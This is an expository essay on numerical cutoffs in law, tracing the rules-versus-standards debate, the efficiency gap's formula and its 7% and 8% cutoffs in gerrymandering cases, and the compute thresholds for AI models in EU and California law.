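# Numerical Thresholds in Law: The Efficiency Gap and the Design of Compute and Capability Thresholds for AI

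## What a numerical cutoff does in a legal test

A numerical threshold, or cutoff, in law is a value of a measured quantity above or below which a legal consequence follows. Speed limits, voting ages and income-tax bands use quantities that are easy to count. Other thresholds use statistics that researchers devised, such as the efficiency gap, which measures how far an electoral map favours one party. Its proponents suggested cutoffs of 7%, 8% or two seats. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have now written laws that apply to an AI model once its developer has used more than a stated amount of computation to train it. Critics of the efficiency-gap and AI thresholds question both where the cutoffs are set and whether they are based on the right quantity.

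### Rules and standards

Lawyers divide legal commands into rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles an hour" is a rule, and an officer can usually tell whether a driver broke it by reading a speed gun. "Drive reasonably" is a standard. Someone has to decide afterwards whether the driver met it, considering the road, the weather, the traffic and the state of the brakes. Lawyers call a rule "bright-line" when it depends on a fixed, checkable fact such as a number.

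The most relevant economic account of this choice, Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court settles the content of a standard afterward. A rule usually takes more work to create, because lawmakers who set a speed limit of 50 must first study crashes and stopping distances. Lawmakers who write "reasonably" instead can skip that study. But a standard takes more work to use, since every driver has to guess what a court would consider reasonable, and every court has to decide.

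If settling on a number costs F more than writing a vague phrase, and each later use of the number saves s, the savings cover the extra cost after F/s uses. A number that applies to millions of drivers reaches that point quickly. A law aimed at a dozen companies uses its number far less often, so the case for a bright line there depends more on Kaplow's other point, that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out in advance what it requires. A company would want to know whether the law covers an expensive project before starting it.

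Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complicated law, a distinction that reappears in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A speed rule can set forty different limits, by vehicle, road and hour of the day, and still be a rule. So the complaint that a threshold is crude may be an argument for a more detailed rule, with a second number or an exception, rather than for abandoning numbers.

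The philosopher Shiffrin (2010) grants that rules offer precision and transparency but argues that the opacity of standards is often a virtue. A driver with a duty to drive reasonably has to think about road conditions, while a driver with a speed limit of 50 can go 49 through fog and still believe they are obeying the law. This worry is more serious when the people subject to a rule have good lawyers and can deliberately stay just within the limit.

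### Proxies and their errors

Traffic officials measure speed as a proxy for danger, which is hard to measure directly. Any proxy will get some cases wrong. A sober, skilled driver doing 60 on an empty road at dawn may break the speed limit without endangering anyone. The limit is over-inclusive here because it catches a case the law has no reason to catch. It is under-inclusive when it permits someone to drive at 45 in fog on bald tyres, since lawmakers wrote it to prevent that kind of danger.

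Moving the number reduces one error but increases the other. A limit of 60 would allow the dawn driver to go that fast, but also many people who ought to slow down. To reduce both errors, lawmakers need a better proxy or a second test alongside the first. They also have to accept some wrong results, because a number works as a rule only if officials apply it even in awkward cases. If judges excuse everyone who can show that 60 was safe that morning, the law once again requires only that people drive reasonably.

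Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as one multiplication. EU law sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California law sets one ten times as high, at 10^26.

The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats compute as a proxy for what a model is capable of. Recital 111 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capabilities (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text). EU lawmakers also conceded there that people might understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. That partly explains why they wanted a proxy, since a developer can estimate compute before there is a finished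 model to test.

The California Legislature acknowledged under-inclusion in the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on developers of the most advanced models. It wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it might then need to pass another law.

### Why 50 and not 51

Even when the proxy is good, evidence about where to put the line tends to yield a range rather than a point. In many US states, according to the motoring site MotorBiscuit, officials measure how fast cars travel on a road, find the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below, and set the limit within 5 miles an hour of it. If that speed is 47, the method rules out limits of 30 and 70 but allows both 45 and 50, so officials still have to pick one.

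The best-known judicial statement of this problem comes from *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman*, a 1928 U.S. Supreme Court case about a mortgage tax. Kentucky charged 20 cents per $100 to record a mortgage, but only if the loan ran for five years or more. Louisville Gas had issued $18.8 million of thirty-year bonds, paid the tax of roughly $37,600 under protest, and sued to get it back. Justice Holmes would have upheld the tax. He wrote that a line has to be drawn somewhere between night and day, or childhood and maturity, and that anyone who looks at the line by itself will think it arbitrary, because it might nearly as well sit a little to one side. But when a line is necessary and no mathematics or logic can fix it, Holmes thought judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

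Justice Brandeis backed this up with a long list of cutoffs that the Court had already let stand. Inspections applied to mines with at least six workers, fire inspections applied to hotels with at least 50 rooms, and a mine had to provide a washroom if at least 20 employees asked for one.

Holmes and Brandeis lost by five votes to four, but all nine justices agreed that legislatures may draw lines. They split over whether this line had anything to do with the reason for the tax. Justice Sutherland, for the majority, pointed out that two otherwise identical loans might differ only in running for 59 months or 60. His main objection, though, was that the length of a loan bears on how much the recording is worth to the lender, which could justify charging more for long loans than for short ones but not charging some borrowers and exempting others entirely. A challenger therefore probably does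 better to attack what a number measures than to argue that a nearby number would have served as well.

Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, goes further than Holmes. He considers decisions under genuine uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. In some of these, an agency has no first-order reason for its choice, meaning no reason to think one option better than another, but it has a good second-order reason to settle on one. In one of his examples, the Securities and Exchange Commission had to decide whether a certain financial product counted as an annuity under federal law. The Commission believed that continuing legal doubt was the worst outcome and that either answer would promote competition. Vermeule argues that courts should defer to such choices, and that in some cases even a coin flip would be rational.

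Justice Kagan wrote in a deportation case that the Supreme Court would reverse a coin-flip policy "in an instant". Vermeule finds it unclear whether she meant every coin flip or only that one. They may disagree less than they seem to, because Vermeule accepts an arbitrary choice only after an agency has put adequate resources into finding out what it can, and he thinks courts should still check that it has. Officials setting a speed limit have decades of crash data and seldom reach the point where an arbitrary choice is acceptable, but officials setting a threshold for AI models that nobody has built yet may reach that point rather soon.

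### A number without reasons

"Arbitrary" has a harsher meaning in American administrative law, where courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious" or an abuse of discretion. Judges applying this standard look for a failure of reasoning. In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), for example, the D.C. Circuit threw out a numerical cutoff even though the agency had used a formula to set it.

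Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1992 to prevent cable companies from growing so large that they could unfairly impede the flow of programming to viewers. In 1993 the FCC capped each company at 30% of all subscribers. By 1999 it was defending the cap with a calculation of the "open field", the share of the market that a new channel needs to have available in order to survive:

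open field = (subscribers needed ÷ total subscribers) ÷ share of viewers reached once a cable company agrees to carry the channel

The FCC estimated that a channel needed 15 million of about 80 million subscribers, which it rounded up to 20%. It assumed that a channel would reach half the viewers of the companies carrying it, so the channel needed an "open field" of 40% of the market, served by companies that might carry it. If the two largest companies each had 30% of the market and both refused the channel, 40% would remain. In 2001 the court rejected this reasoning because the FCC had no evidence that companies colluded to refuse channels. If only one company refused, a cap of 60% would have left the same open field.

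The FCC recalculated using 19.03 million subscribers needed, 96 million subscribers in total, and a reach of 27.42%. Those inputs give an open field of about 72%, which the FCC treated as 70%, so a single company could have no more than 30%. The cap was the same as in 1993, even though the formula and every input had changed. The judges noted this with a dry "mirabile dictu" (wonderful to relate).

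The court struck down the cap because the FCC had not adequately accounted for satellite television, not because of the coincidence, which was not itself a legal error. Satellite had grown from 18% to 33% of subscribers in the six years before the new rule, giving channels another way to reach viewers, and the court had expressly told the FCC to take it into account. But the FCC based its figure for the subscribers needed on data that ended in 2001 and left satellite out of its figure for reach. The FCC argued that the adjustment would be difficult. The court answered that difficulty may excuse a simplifying assumption but not the omission of such a plainly relevant variable. The court would also have struck down a 31% cap if the FCC had justified it the same way.

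When an agency has done the supporting analysis, judges mostly accept the exact value it chose. According to the case-law site Syfert, later courts quote a formula from *Leather Industries v. EPA*, under which they defer if the line-drawing "does not appear irrational" and the challenger has not shown that its consequences are dire. But a justification can weaken over time. In a case about official forecasts of biofuel production, the D.C. Circuit (2013) observed that a method of prediction "can look more arbitrary the longer it is applied", because there is more experience to check it against.

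### What the number is for

The speed limit of 50 ordinarily settles liability. A driver going 51 has committed an offence, and proof of careful driving is no defence. Exceeding the FCC's cap was equally conclusive.

A legislature could instead create a rebuttable presumption, so that a court treats driving at 51 as dangerous unless the driver proves otherwise. It could create a safe harbour below 50, so that courts treat anyone under that speed as compliant and judge faster drivers case by case. It could also require the police to examine any incident at 51 or above, without presuming the result. In the weakest version, the court weighs the speed as one piece of evidence, along with the fog and the tyres.

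The two AI laws use their cutoffs differently. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission may also designate a model on other grounds. California uses its number in a definition. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that a "frontier model" is a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) whose training used more than 10^26 operations, so a developer above the cutoff cannot avoid the label by showing that the model is weak.

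How accurate a number has to be depends on which of these roles it has. If it fixes liability, anyone it wrongly catches suffers an injustice that no one can correct at trial. A presumption lets a party who is wrongly caught rebut it at their own expense, but it does nothing about cases the number wrongly misses, since nobody below the line will come forward. A safe harbour that is too wide protects the conduct lawmakers were worried about. A number that is only evidence can be fairly rough without doing much harm, but it also provides little of the advance certainty that made a rule attractive.

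Anyone drafting such a test therefore has to decide what to measure and where to set the threshold. They must also decide how to measure it, who will do so and when, because people close to a threshold have a strong incentive to land on the side that favors them. They must then decide the consequences of crossing the threshold, and how and when it will be revised. In practice, drafters will go back and forth between these choices, since a threshold that only triggers further review can be lower than one that decides the case. The proponents of the efficiency gap had to make most of these choices for electoral maps.

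## A worked case: how the efficiency gap and its cutoffs are calculated

American states redraw their electoral districts after the census every ten years, and in many states the politicians who will run in the new districts also vote on the map. A party that controls this process can gerrymander, or draw the lines to win more seats with the same votes. It can "pack" the other party's supporters into a few districts that they win by far more votes than they need, and "crack" the rest by spreading them across several districts where they narrowly lose.

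Packing and cracking both leave the other party with votes that don't help it win anything. Stephanopoulos and McGhee (2015), in *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap*, built a legal test on that observation. McGhee, a political scientist, had devised the measure a year earlier, and Stephanopoulos is a law professor. They count a vote as wasted if it went to a losing candidate, or if it went to a winner who already had the half needed to win. For two parties, A and B:

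efficiency gap = (B's wasted votes − A's wasted votes) ÷ all votes cast

A positive result means that the map favours A.

The efficiency gap's proponents designed the test with Justice Kennedy in mind. In a 2006 case about Texas's districts, he had considered partisan bias, an older measure that compares the seats each party would win if the statewide vote were tied. He was wary of striking down a map because of a hypothetical election, and he couldn't see how the Court would decide "how much partisan dominance is too much" without data on other maps. The efficiency gap uses actual election results, and its proponents offered the cutoffs to address his second concern.

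### From wasted votes to a short formula

Stephanopoulos and McGhee's example is a state with ten districts of 100 voters each. Party A wins 55% of the vote and eight of the ten seats.

| Districts | Votes for A | Votes for B | Wasted by A | Wasted by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 70 each | 30 each | 20 each | 30 each |
| 4 to 8 | 54 each | 46 each | 4 each | 46 each |
| 9 and 10 | 35 each | 65 each | 35 each | 15 each |
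| Whole state | 550 | 450 | 150 | 350 |

B wastes 200 more votes than A out of 1,000, so the gap is 20% in A's favour. That is also two seats out of ten, because A would have won six seats if both parties had wasted equally. (The example treats 50 votes as enough to win a district. Requiring 51 raises the gap to 20.6%.)

Measuring partisan bias on the same map produces the opposite result. To simulate a tied election, an analyst takes five votes from A in every district. A then loses districts 4 to 8 and keeps three of its eight seats, so the map appears biased against A.

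If every district has the same turnout, nobody needs to count wasted votes district by district. Let v be A's share of the statewide vote and s its share of the seats. A needs half the votes in each district it wins, so its useful votes come to s/2 of all votes cast, and it wastes the remainder, v − s/2. By the same reasoning B wastes (1 − v) − (1 − s)/2. Subtracting A's waste from B's and rearranging gives

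efficiency gap = (s − 50%) − 2 × (v − 50%)

For the example this is (80% − 50%) − 2 × (55% − 50%), which is 20% again.

As the mathematicians Bernstein and Duchin (2017) pointed out in *A formula goes to court*, the gap depends only on statewide votes and statewide seats, however the votes are spread among the districts. The formula also implies a particular idea of fairness, because the gap stays at zero only if a party gains two percentage points of seats for every extra point of votes.

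The short formula assumes equal turnout across districts, which is only approximately true. In North Carolina's 2016 congressional election, Republicans won 53.3% of the two-party vote and 10 of 13 seats, for which the formula gives a gap of 20.3%. The political scientist Simon Jackman counted the wasted votes directly in a report attached to the League of Women Voters of North Carolina's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 26(a)(2) Expert Disclosures* (2017). Democrats wasted 1,592,127 votes and Republicans 702,868, out of about 4.59 million, for a gap of 19.4%. The difference hardly matters when the gap is that large, but it could decide the case for a map within a point of a cutoff, so a court or legislature adopting the measure would have to specify which calculation it meant.

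### Wisconsin in 2012

The efficiency gap became famous through a challenge to the map that Wisconsin's Republican legislators drew for the State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature. A later court filing, *Defendants Response to Show Cause Order Regarding Court Consultant* (2022), repeats the U.S. Supreme Court's figures for the 2012 election. Republicans won 60 of the 99 seats with 48.6% of the two-party vote. Sixty seats is 60.6% of the chamber, so the gap is

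(60.6% − 50%) − 2 × (48.6% − 50%) = 10.6% + 2.8% = 13.4%

With a gap of zero, Republicans would have won 47.2% of the seats, or about 47. They won 13 more. This result fits the trial evidence Bernstein and Duchin describe, of gaps between 10% and 13% in the state's three most recent Assembly elections.

The seat count is known exactly, but the vote share is often partly an estimate because some candidates run unopposed. Giving them 100% of the support in their districts would overstate their party's popularity. Stephanopoulos and McGhee found that in 95% of the state legislative districts where a Democrat had run unopposed, Republicans took at least 12% of the vote in years when they ran a candidate. So analysts estimate how people would have voted in a contested race. Any error in the statewide vote share produces an error twice as large in the efficiency gap. If Republicans really had 49.6%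 support in Wisconsin, the gap would be 11.4%.

Cover (2018), in *Quantifying Partisan Gerrymandering*, warns that a party could make its gerrymander look milder by suppressing the other side's votes. If the seats don't change, each point by which suppression lowers the opponent's vote share reduces the efficiency gap by two points.

### How two seats and 8% became the cutoffs

To find out what gaps are normal, Stephanopoulos and McGhee calculated them for elections from 1972 to 2012. They covered state houses (the lower chambers of state legislatures) wherever they had usable results, and congressional maps in states with at least eight districts. The median gap was close to zero for both kinds of map. For most of the period, the average size of state house gaps, ignoring which party they favored, was about 5%.

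They chose cutoffs of two seats for congressional maps, which marked the worst 14% of the historical record, and 8% for state house maps, which marked the worst 12%. Each cutoff was about 1.5 standard deviations from the average. They rejected a cutoff of zero because almost every map ever enacted would exceed it, and because the Supreme Court had accepted that some partisan advantage is lawful.

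The cutoff for congressional maps is a number of seats because every state's delegation sits in the same national chamber, where parties care about how many seats they hold. An 8% gap equaled about four seats in California, which then had 53 districts, and less than half a seat in Connecticut, which had five. State houses are separate chambers, ranging from 40 members in Alaska to 400 in New Hampshire, so a share of seats is the fairer way to compare them.

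In a footnote, Stephanopoulos and McGhee explain why they didn't choose 10% for state houses. A 10% cutoff would have matched the Court's rule on unequal district populations, under which a state must justify a legislative map with a deviation above 10%. They thought this coincidence was a poor reason to be more lenient on state houses than on Congress. Only the worst 5% of past maps would have exceeded a 10% cutoff.

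These percentiles measure how unusual a map is, not how unfair it is. If every state gerrymandered heavily for forty years, an 8% gap would become ordinary but no more acceptable. The same footnote derives the cutoffs a second way, which seems more useful to a court. A map with a gap right at either cutoff in its first election had roughly a 10% chance of favouring the other party in at least one of the decade's four remaining elections. A court can use this to assess whether voters would soon undo the advantage without its help, although someone still had to decide that a 10% chance was low enough.

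### Testing whether the gap will last

A large gap in one election may disappear in the next. Of the 167 state house maps in the study, 78 favoured different parties at different times in the same decade. Stephanopoulos and McGhee therefore added a second condition. The analyst moves the parties' vote shares up and down, by as much as 5.5 points for a state house and 7.5 for Congress, and recalculates the gap at each step. These ranges cover four-fifths of the swings that states had experienced within a decade. The map is presumptively unlawful only if the gap exceeds the cutoff and favours the same party at every step.

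Seven congressional maps had gaps of at least two seats in 2012, but only four also met this condition. The gaps in Michigan, North Carolina and Texas could have shifted to favour the Democrats within the tested range. Of the 14 state house maps with gaps above 8%, all but Florida's also met the condition.

By Jackman's figures, North Carolina's congressional map had an efficiency gap of 21.4% in favour of Republicans in 2012 and 21.1% in 2014, and a similar replacement map had a gap of 19.4% in 2016. The vote swing that might have reversed this advantage did not occur. One state isn't enough to show that the ranges are too wide, but a condition meant to prevent false alarms can also keep a persistently lopsided map from being flagged.

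It also reintroduces hypothetical elections. Stephanopoulos and McGhee criticised partisan bias for assuming that every district swings by the same amount, but their own simulations make the same assumption. They reply that the gap itself needs no simulation and that an analyst could test persistence with other assumptions. They are right about the gap, but their legal test still needs some forecast of how votes will shift.

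A map that fails both conditions is presumed unlawful, but the state can rebut the presumption by showing that the gap resulted from a legitimate policy it applied consistently, such as keeping counties whole, or that the state's political geography made the gap unavoidable. The challengers can answer with an alternative map that serves the same policy with a smaller gap.

### Jackman's 7%, and his other numbers

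Jackman, an expert witness for the challengers in both Wisconsin and North Carolina, instead judged persistence by what had happened to earlier maps after their first election. In the Wisconsin case he proposed a cutoff of 7% for state legislative maps, applied to the first election under a new map. He reported that, for 95% of maps, a court using this cutoff would either leave the map in place or could strike it down with confidence that it would have kept favouring the same party.

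That 95% counts every map below the cutoff as a success, so the error rate among maps above the cutoff can be much higher than 5%. Suppose one map in ten exceeded 7%. The overall figure could still be 95% if half of those maps would have gone on to favour the other party at some point. A court deciding whether to strike down a particular map needs to know the error rate among the maps above the cutoff.

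For North Carolina, Jackman used 512 congressional elections held under 136 maps in 25 states between 1972 and 2016, and arrived at quite different cutoffs. For the gap in a map's first election, he recommended 12% in states with 7 to 15 congressional districts and 7.5% in states with more. He found that maps above these cutoffs almost always went on to have an average gap favouring the same party. He also expected large gaps to shrink, and predicted that North Carolina's gap, which was 19.4% in 2016, would average 12% over the rest of the map's life, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 23%. He estimated a 98.62% probability that this average would still favour Republicans.

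Jackman also calculated how large a gap must be before it is more likely than not to have moved one seat from one party to the other. That size is 8% in the smaller delegations and 5% in those with more than 15 districts. His recommended cutoffs are higher because he also wanted confidence that the advantage would continue.

Jackman's cutoffs differ from the two-seat rule. In a state with eight districts, two seats is a gap of 25%, about twice Jackman's cutoff there. In California, two seats was less than 4%, about half his cutoff there, so a map with a 5% gap would have exceeded the two-seat limit but not Jackman's. Both proposals draw on about forty years of congressional results, so they differ mostly because of their different aims. Stephanopoulos and McGhee wanted to catch maps with an unusual effect on the House of Representatives, while Jackman wanted a cutoff above which a map's first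 results reliably predict its later ones.

Neither proposal covers the smallest states. In a state with four districts where one party wins 55% of the vote, the gap is 10% against that party if it wins two seats and 15% in its favour if it wins three. Every possible result exceeds 8%, so the map would fail an 8% cutoff however the legislature drew it. Bernstein and Duchin counted 21 states with four or fewer congressional districts. Stephanopoulos and McGhee left out states that never had eight districts, and Jackman's analysis excludes states with fewer than seven.

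### Proportional results that break the rule

Suppose that a party wins 60% of the votes and 60% of the seats. Most people would call that fair, but the formula gives

(60% − 50%) − 2 × (60% − 50%) = −10%

This exceeds the 8% cutoff, so the map counts as a presumptive gerrymander against the majority party if the gap also persists. Stephanopoulos and McGhee give the same example in a footnote. When each party's share of seats matches its share of votes, the size of the gap equals the difference between the winner's vote share and 50%, so a proportional result exceeds the cutoff once the winner has more than 58% of the vote. In a closely divided state, a proportional result produces only a small gap. In Wisconsin in 2012, it would have been 1.4%.

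Stephanopoulos and McGhee defend the two-for-one ratio by pointing out that elections with single-member districts usually give the larger party a bonus in seats. They argue that their formula supplies a standard for how big the bonus should be, which earlier scholars lacked. Bernstein and Duchin accept that such bonuses occur but deny that this makes the two-for-one ratio the right target. They consider this objection the most serious one against the formula.

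McGhee returned to the point in 2017, arguing in *The efficiency gap is a measure, not a test* that the ratio follows mathematically from counting wasted votes and was never a design goal. He also argued that it binds a state only as strictly as a court applies it, and that allowing a gap of up to 8% leaves room for many other ratios. This is only a partial answer, because an 8% allowance lets a party with 60% of the vote win anything from 62% to 78% of the seats, which still excludes the proportional result of 60%. A court could widen the range, but its centre would remain at 70%.

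A small change to the formula would alter which results score zero. *A Relative Efficiency Gap Formula for Measuring Political Gerrymandering* (Tapp 2017) proposes comparing the proportion of its own votes that each party wastes. In the 60% example, the larger party wastes 30 of its 60 points of vote share and the smaller party wastes 20 of its 40. Each has wasted half, so the relative gap is zero, as it is for every proportional result when turnout is equal. Wisconsin's 2012 map still looks bad, since Republicans wasted about 38% of their votes and Democrats about 62%. *Measuring Political Gerrymandering* (Tapp 2018), a later survey of the variants, concludes that one of them is preferable to the original.

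Stephanopoulos argued on Election Law Blog that there is little need to find a single best measure, because the measures largely agree in competitive states. That agreement is useful to a court in a state like Wisconsin, but less useful for writing a general rule, which would also have to work in states where one party regularly wins 60% of the vote.

If a party wins more than 79% of the vote, its gap is worse than −8% even if it wins every seat, so every possible map fails. Stephanopoulos and McGhee reply that this almost never happens. No party had won more than 75% of the statewide vote in state legislative elections since 1982. In congressional elections, a party had done so in 18 of 800 cases, all in the South or in states with fewer than four districts.

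### Close races and safe seats

In a district that splits 51 to 49, the losing party wastes 49 votes and the winner wastes one. If two of the winner's voters switch sides, those figures swap. Bernstein and Duchin object that a late swing across several close districts could therefore make a map look gerrymandered when it isn't. Flipping one such seat moves the efficiency gap by about 1 percentage point in Wisconsin's Assembly and about 10 points in a state with ten districts.

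McGhee calls this volatility "a feature, not a bug". If the advantage from packing and cracking comes and goes, he thinks judges should know that before they intervene. That is reasonable, but the volatility also makes one election's gap weak evidence about a map. In his earlier work, a map's gap in one election was a relatively weak predictor of its gap in the next. The persistence test therefore matters at least as much as the choice between 7% and 8%.

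Safe seats cause the reverse problem. A district that splits 75 to 25 has 25 wasted votes on each side. A legislature could divide a state into such districts, half safe for each party, and the gap would be zero even though no general election was in doubt. Cover adds that a map of uncompetitive districts can pass even if it is lopsided. A party with 59% of the vote could take 75% of the seats, enough to override a veto, with a gap of 25% − 18% = 7%.

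So the 8% cutoff wrongly flags some proportional results and misses maps like Cover's. On the second problem, McGhee replies that competitiveness is a different concept and needs its own measure. Cover partly agrees. He considers the gap a useful indicator where the parties are evenly matched and the gap persists, as in Wisconsin, but he argues against making it the only definition of a gerrymander.

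The formula also leaves out district shape. According to *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering* (2017), no system for drawing districts can always combine equal populations, compact shapes and a small efficiency gap. Depending on where a party's voters live, sometimes only bizarrely shaped districts will bring the gap down. This is a good argument for letting states rebut the presumption, as Stephanopoulos and McGhee proposed, rather than treating 8% as an automatic limit.

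### A measure and a test

McGhee's general answer to the critics is that they confuse a measure with a legal test. He argues that the gap should capture one thing well, and that a court should combine it with whatever else the court cares about. Jackman (2017) made the same complaint about North Carolina's experts in *Rebuttal Report*, arguing that they had conflated the gap with the three-part test that included it.

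The distinction answers many objections, including those about shape and competitiveness, but it also gives up much of the efficiency gap's appeal. That appeal was that one simple number might settle a question the courts had failed to resolve for decades. Bernstein and Duchin call this simplicity illusory, because responsible use requires extra modelling and judgment about which states the formula suits. They also worry that people outside court will drop the safeguards and treat the number as the definition of gerrymandering.

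A test still needs a cutoff, but nobody in this debate has shown why it should be 7% rather than 6%. McGhee says that even 8% is "just a suggestion". The choice matters, because raising the state house cutoff from 8% to 10% would cut the share of past maps above it from 12% to 5%. Stephanopoulos and McGhee suggested that courts could wait to pick a number. Judges could strike down maps with very large gaps, uphold those with very small ones and let a cutoff emerge from later cases. Wisconsin's 13.4% gap was above 7%, 8% and 10%, so the first court to consider the measure did not have to choose a cutoff.

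## How courts and legislatures received the efficiency-gap cutoffs

In *Whitford v. Nichol* (2016), later known as *Whitford v. Gill*, the challengers asked a three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to presume a map unlawful once its efficiency gap passed 7%. Two of the three judges ruled for the challengers but declined to adopt the presumption.

The judges required proof that lawmakers had intended to entrench their party, that the map would have that effect for the whole decade, and that no legitimate aim explained it. To assess the map's effect, they relied mainly on the results of two elections and on forecasts of how the map would respond to a swing in votes, including one by the map-drawers' own consultant. They then cited the efficiency gap as "corroborative evidence". They said they had not decided that any particular gap makes a map presumptively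 unconstitutional. Because Wisconsin's 2012 gap was about six points above the challengers' cutoff, they wrote that "we need not reach the propriety of the 7% number".

Because the map's gap was well above the proposed cutoff, the judges could also avoid other hard questions. One of the challengers' experts counted wasted votes district by district and got 11.69%, while Jackman's short formula gave 13%. The judges preferred the full count but saw no need to reject the formula. The state's expert, Sean Trende, calculated that 600 more Democratic votes across two close districts would have cut the gap to about 9.5%, but he conceded that this was still above the cutoff. If the gap had been 8%, the judges would have had to choose a method and decide how to treat a measure so sensitive to a few hundred votes.

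The state also argued that the gap was over-inclusive and under-inclusive, since courts and commissions sometimes draw maps with large gaps and some notorious gerrymanders have small ones. The majority answered that a neutral map would survive because nobody could prove partisan intent. Judge Griesbach, dissenting, thought this protection was weak. He wrote that there will always be some evidence of partisan intent when one party controls the process, so the gap would end up deciding the case. He also pointed to Wisconsin's previous map, which federal judges had drawn and whose gap averaged 7.6% in the Republicans' favour over the 2000s.

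Griesbach's best argument was for requiring proof that a *large* gap was likely to last. Jackman had shown only that a map starting above 7% would probably keep favouring the same party, which a map does even if its gap falls from 8% to 2%. Jackman's own estimates support Griesbach. A map starting at 7% would average about 5.3% over its life, and Wisconsin's, starting at 13.3%, would average 9.5%. Interpolating between the two, a map would have to start at roughly 9.5% to average 7%. This objection therefore supports a higher cutoff, but Wisconsin's map would still have exceeded it.

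### The justices and the 7% line

Wisconsin appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court heard *Gill v. Whitford* in October 2017. In the transcript, Chief Justice Roberts imagined an intelligent person on the street asking why the Democrats had won a case and hearing that "EG was greater than 7 percent". Roberts thought this person would call the explanation "a bunch of baloney" and conclude that the Court simply preferred Democrats. He added that the answer "doesn't sound like language in the Constitution". He was worried about the Court's reputation, and a better-calibrated number would not have addressed that concern.

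Justice Gorsuch had nearly the opposite complaint, that the trial court had used some efficiency gap and some partisan symmetry without saying how much of each. He compared this to his steak rub ("A pinch of this, a pinch of that?") and wanted to know what a state would have to do to stay out of court. Paul Smith, for the challengers, suggested applying three measures of asymmetry and treating disagreement among them as a sign that a map might not be a good one to strike down. It's hard to see what could have satisfied both justices, because a precise formula would have met Gorsuch's objection but required the kind of explanation Roberts did not want to read out.

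Justice Alito thought the efficiency gap was too new. McGhee had published it in 2014, the lawsuit followed a year later, and Alito listed open questions such as how to treat uncontested races. Wisconsin's lawyer added that ten of the 17 worst maps in one of the challengers' charts came from courts, commissions or bipartisan deals. Smith replied that the test would first require one-party control of the state, which would exclude those maps. That requirement would not show how much of the gap on a partisan map comes from where people live.

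Even Justice Kagan, who was sympathetic, asked "Where do you draw the line?" She also observed that Wisconsin's map crossed almost any possible line.

The Supreme Court did not rule on the efficiency-gap cutoffs in *Gill v. Whitford*. In June 2018 all nine justices agreed that the challengers had not shown standing, the personal injury that a plaintiff needs to sue in federal court. The Court threw out the judgment and sent the case back (SCOTUSblog, *Gill v. Whitford*). Roberts wrote, in a passage quoted by Althouse (2018), "We need not doubt the plaintiffs' math." The problem was that the gap is "an average measure" of how parties fare across a state, while a voter casts a ballot in one district. William Whitford, the lead plaintiff, lived in a heavily Democratic part of Madison and would have had a Democratic representative under any plausible map.

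Raising the efficiency-gap cutoff from 7% to 10% would not have helped the plaintiff. Using a statewide measure hurt his case because it could not show which voters a map had packed or cracked. A legislature hardly faces this difficulty, since it can regulate statewide effects without first finding an injured voter.

### "How much is too much?"

A year later, in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not decide these claims. Five justices ruled against challengers to North Carolina's Republican-drawn congressional map, which had an efficiency gap of 19.4%, and to a Democratic-drawn map in Maryland.

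Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution lets legislatures consider politics when they draw districts, so a court cannot object to partisanship as such and has to decide when there is too much of it. The U.S. Supreme Court demanded a "clear, manageable, and politically neutral" standard for that decision. A court would first need an idea of a fair map, which might mean many competitive districts, seats roughly in proportion to votes, or districts that follow county lines and keep communities together. These ideals conflict, and Roberts found no basis in the Constitution for choosing among them. A judge who did choose one would then have to ask "How much is too much?", and Roberts found no legal answer to that question either.

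Kagan addressed both stages in her dissent. She would have used each state's own geography and districting rules as the baseline. An expert had used a computer to draw 3,000 North Carolina maps under those rules, without partisan aims, and every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map did. Her first answer to the majority's question was therefore "This much is too much." She added that judges routinely decide whether a harm is "substantial" without setting a percentage. Roberts replied by asking whether a map 20%, 40% or 60% away from the middle of the simulated maps would be acceptable, and why.

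Kagan is persuasive about the cases before her, because a court can strike down the worst map anyone has drawn without yet deciding where the boundary lies. But her answer gives little guidance to a legislature drawing a moderately partisan map, and Roberts was thinking of the many lawsuits that would follow. The majority's deeper objection was about the role of courts. If the Constitution contains no standard of electoral fairness, then no cutoff can measure departures from it, however carefully derived.

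Roberts noted that state constitutions and statutes could supply the missing standards. He mentioned Missouri, where voters had recently created the post of state demographer to draw legislative districts.

### North Carolina's safe harbour

The Supreme Court of North Carolina took up that suggestion in *Harper v. Hall* in February 2022. It held, by four votes to three, that the state constitution forbids extreme partisan gerrymanders. The majority declined to fix a complete set of measures or conclusive thresholds, but said that 7% was a workable line for the efficiency gap and that, without other evidence, a court could presume a map below it constitutional.

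Jackman proposed 7% as the point at which a court should become suspicious of a map, but North Carolina used it as the point below which a map was presumed constitutional. A map above 7% lost that presumption but did not automatically fail.

The court also discussed the same percentage for maps with very different numbers of seats. North Carolina now has 14 congressional districts, so one seat moves the gap by 7.1 points. If the parties tie in the statewide vote, a map that splits the seats seven to seven has a gap of zero, and one that splits them eight to six has a gap of 7.1%, just outside the safe harbour. In the 120-seat state house, a party with the same tied vote could win 68 seats, eight more than half, and the map would still be within the safe harbour.

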